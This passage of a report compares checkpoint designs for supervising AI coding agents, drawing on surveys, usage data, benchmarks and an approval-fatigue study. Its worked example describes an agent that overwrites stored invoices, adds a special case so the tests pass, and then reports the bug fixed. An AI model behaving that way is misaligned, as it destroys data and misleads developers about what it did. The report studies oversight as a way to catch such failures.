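The most common reasons therefore concern the goal or the approach, and danger is a less common reason. When asked where an agent should pause, 65% of respondents chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

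Developers tended to want check-ins where they had seen agents go wrong. Of those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted agents to pause when they used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. The researchers found no significant link of this kind for repeated unsuccessful actions, the item closest to a stuck agent.

These are stated preferences and recollections, so they cannot show whether a pause would have improved the work. The sample is also far from random. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, and excluded 251 of the others because people finished the survey implausibly fast.

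The answers also suggest that careful developers don't check everything. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference could be due to chance.

### What developers do

Usage records don't rely on people's memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

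The two trends are consistent, because a developer who approves every action can object when the prompt appears, while one who has switched approval off has to interrupt. Experienced users therefore seem to supervise differently, not necessarily less. But anyone who reached 750 sessions within about five months was an unusually heavy user, so these people may have worked differently from the start.

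Claude sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32% of the total, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which roughly matches the survey. In another 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Some of these agents were probably stuck, although a slow command would count too.

Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though this doesn't show that it asked the right questions.

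The expertise of the person directing the agent also seems to matter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A model rated each person's expertise in the task. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or repeated attempts, 15% of experts still succeeded with firm evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices. Novices gave up without any code written in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

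These comparisons adjust for the kind and value of the work, but the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. It based the expertise rating partly on whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert.

### Reading a run and steering it

A developer has to find where the agent went wrong before correcting a diagnosis. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents about this. Most reviewed a run only after it had finished, but watched more closely when a task was ambiguous or risky. They complained that logs showed symptoms, such as a failed command, but not the cause. They also disliked having to choose between letting a bad run continue and restarting it, which would discard the good work too.

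The researchers built VibeTrace, a tool that draws an agent's run as a branching diagram and lets the user restart from any earlier step. In one session, an agent designed a web page for meal suggestions in a style the user didn't want. The user went back to the point just before the agent began writing code and told it to settle the design first. Restarting from there kept the earlier discussion of features.

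In a controlled test, 20 people answered questions about ten recorded runs, such as where an error occurred and what caused it:

| | Ordinary log | VibeTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| Average time per question | 99.7 seconds | 44.0 seconds |

This is good evidence that a clearer display helps people understand a run. It does not show that they would then steer the agent better, because the participants did not steer an agent in this test.

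VibeTrace can also turn corrections into written instructions for later tasks. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 68% of attempts on 20 held-out SWE-bench tasks with these instructions and 65% without them. The feedback came from the benchmark's tests and a fixed hint to look for the root cause more carefully. With only 100 attempts in each condition, a gain of three successes could easily be chance.

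### Do stronger models need fewer corrections?

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, measured how much correction different agents need on the same work. They turned 109 recorded sessions into tasks, each with the original code, the developer's first request and a list of what the developer wanted later on. A language model plays the developer:

1. The agent works until it finishes its turn.
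2. The simulated developer reads a summary of what the agent did and changed.
3. It compares this with the original developer's goals and the conditions under which they spoke up.
4. It either stays silent, which is the default, or sends one message, such as a redirection or a new requirement.

The correction score is the number of explicit corrections plus 0.2 for each nudge, a message that only hints at a problem. "The invoice total is still wrong" is a correction, and "are you sure about the rounding?" is a nudge. New requirements and neutral questions don't count.

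| Model | Tasks solved | Correction score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Stronger models needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92. The best and worst models account for most of this pattern. The four models that solved 52% to 58% of the tasks had almost identical correction scores, and the weaker two of them scored slightly lower.

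The two measures also overlap by design, because the simulated developer objects to wrong or incomplete work, which is also more likely to fail. It is therefore to be expected that weaker models draw more corrections. A more useful result is that even the best model needed more than one correction per task on average.

The simulation seems realistic. Four people compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance. But the simulated developer cannot interrupt the agent mid-turn, so the benchmark doesn't measure the value of stopping a bad run early.

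Anthropic reports that when its staff used Claude Code for their own work, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models probably contributed, but the staff also had more practice and a better product by December.

### Agents that ask questions

A developer has to spot a problem before correcting it. An agent that asks a good question saves the developer that effort, but it has to notice that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 tasks. Agents could get each one by asking a simulated person a specific question. These are the results for the software tasks, with three attempts each:

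| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

The fall is steep partly because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. An agent that asks about each of four gaps with a probability of 0.35 would ask about all four only 1.5% of the time. At 0.8, it would do so 41% of the time. The last column is therefore a better measure of how well agents notice what they don't know, and it is still low.

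These models date from early 2026. Scale Labs lists newer ones on its leaderboard for the benchmark, where Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra has 65.32. These scores may not be on the same scale as the pass rates above.

Newer models also benefit from asking. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67% of the tasks. The researchers also gave two smaller models four ways to learn what the client wanted:

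| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions before coding only | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements given at the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions helped the agents a lot, but they stopped too soon. In typical conversations, the nine models tested had fully uncovered only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they started coding.

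The reason asking before coding worked better than asking during it is less clear. Li and colleagues suggest that agents confused old assumptions with new answers. An agent that can ask later may also start coding with fewer questions answered and never return to the rest. Both explanations fit the finding that agents that could ask during coding understood the requirements less well at the end.

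This result seems to conflict with *HiL-Bench*, where many gaps appear only once work has begun. On its database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. However, the agents in *SWE-Clar* could also read the project files before asking, so both results support reading first, then asking, then editing. Letting agents ask questions before coding and again if a new gap appears might work better than either design in *SWE-Clar*, which did not test this combination.

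Answering questions also takes the developer's time. On the software tasks in *HiL-Bench*, only 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions addressed a real gap. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that unnecessary questions can fill the context with irrelevant answers, which may cancel out any benefit. One remedy is to ask only when the answer would change the program's behaviour. *CONTRA* (2026), which uses this rule, identified necessary questions better than Claude Code and OpenHands on a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems.

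### Five checkpoint designs in one run

A checkpoint guarantees a chance to intervene even when the agent has no questions. To compare designs, suppose an agent has to fix the invoice that shows 60 minutes where it should show 90. At step 7 it adopts a false premise:

```
1-6  read the failing test and billing.py
 7   conclude that billing.py rounds away 30 minutes
 8   write a plan: change the rounding
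 9   edit billing.py, run tests       ->  expected 90, got 60
14   edit billing.py, run tests       ->  expected 90, got 60
20   edit billing.py, run tests       ->  expected 90, got 60
31   overwrite the stored invoices with new totals
38   add a special case for "1h30m"   ->  all tests pass
40   report that the bug is fixed
```

Assume that a developer spends 15 seconds on each action, two minutes on a plan, three minutes on a run with repeated failures, one minute on an irreversible action and ten minutes on a final review. Assume also that 30 of every 100 runs reach three failed repairs and ten include an irreversible action. All these figures are invented, and the last two columns count the time if the developer lets every run continue:

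| Checkpoint | First chance to catch the premise | Attention in this run | Attention over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | Step 7 | 10 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| The plan | Step 8 | 2 minutes | 200 minutes |
| After three failed repairs | Step 20 | 3 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Before an irreversible action | Step 31 | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| The end only | Step 40 | 10 minutes | 1,000 minutes |

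Approving every action gives the developer the earliest chance to object, but a poor one, because the prompt may show only a harmless-looking command to search or edit billing.py. To see the problem, the developer would have to read the agent's reasoning or already suspect that the fault is elsewhere.

When a person reviews a plan, the premise is written in it and the agent has not yet edited anything. The restart experiments by Shen and colleagues also support stepping in before the first edit. LongCLI-Bench also measured a benefit from good plans, but supplying a good plan is harder than approving one. If the agent had written its plan at step 3, before it read billing.py, the review would have come too early to catch this premise.

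The stop after failed repairs requires a developer's attention mainly when something has gone wrong. By step 20, three different edits have produced the same result, which should make the developer doubt the diagnosis. The evidence for this design is indirect and comes from the recovery times in *Failure as a Process*, which support a limit well above five steps. The design would miss runs without visible failures, such as the one where GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder.

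A check before irreversible actions is meant to prevent damage, and it may not expose the premise the agent is working from. A developer who sees a request to overwrite the invoices could refuse because there is no backup, and the agent would go back to editing billing.py. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, more developers wanted this check-in than any other, but they were stating a preference about critical code, which doesn't show that the check-in helps agents out of dead ends.

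If the developer reviews the work only at the end, the agent has already overwritten the invoices and all the tests pass. The special case for "1h30m" is visible in the code, but the developer has to read it and ask why it is there. In the same survey, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Most projects need a final review anyway, so the other checkpoints add to the time it takes. In this example, reviewing the plan, repeated failures and irreversible actions would add 300 minutes over 100 runs, less than a third of the time needed to approve every action.

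### The case against frequent checkpoints

People pay less attention to each request as requests pile up, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks, replacing one permission prompt per tester with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

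This measured outcome is worrying, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might do better at work. People who had clicked through 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the human decisions would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. A model can therefore take over much of the screening for danger. The check would not help with the false premise, because it screens for destructive or unauthorised actions, and an edit to billing.py is neither. When the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which is a form of stopping after repeated failure.

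Fatigue is a better argument against approving every action than against checkpoints in general. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some users who rejected plans may have changed their minds, but people evidently read plans more critically than permission prompts.

Prompting a developer also delays the work. If the developer takes two minutes to notice each of 40 prompts, the run spends 80 minutes waiting. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, although the teams that chose it may already have been more productive. An agent can often reduce the delay by continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Some waiting is worthwhile, since in *SWE-Clar* a round of questions at the start raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 6% to 49%.

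The most serious objection is that the person may be wrong. In *SWE-Clar*, a model played the client and had the complete requirements, yet at least 300 of its 4,418 draft answers (7%) were incorrect. A second model reviewed the drafts before the agent saw them and corrected 258 of these errors, but it also made 16 correct answers wrong. The error rate for real clients could be higher or lower.

Wrong advice can do more damage than an agent's own mistake because agents often follow instructions even when the code contradicts them, as they did with outdated rules files. If the developer also believed that billing.py rounds incorrectly, they would approve the plan at step 8, and the agent would have even less reason to question it.

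The agent should test any diagnosis, including the developer's, before acting on it. In this example, a log search like the one described earlier could rule out rounding as the cause before anyone approves the plan. Having fewer checkpoints would not solve the problem, because a developer with the wrong diagnosis can put it in the first request.
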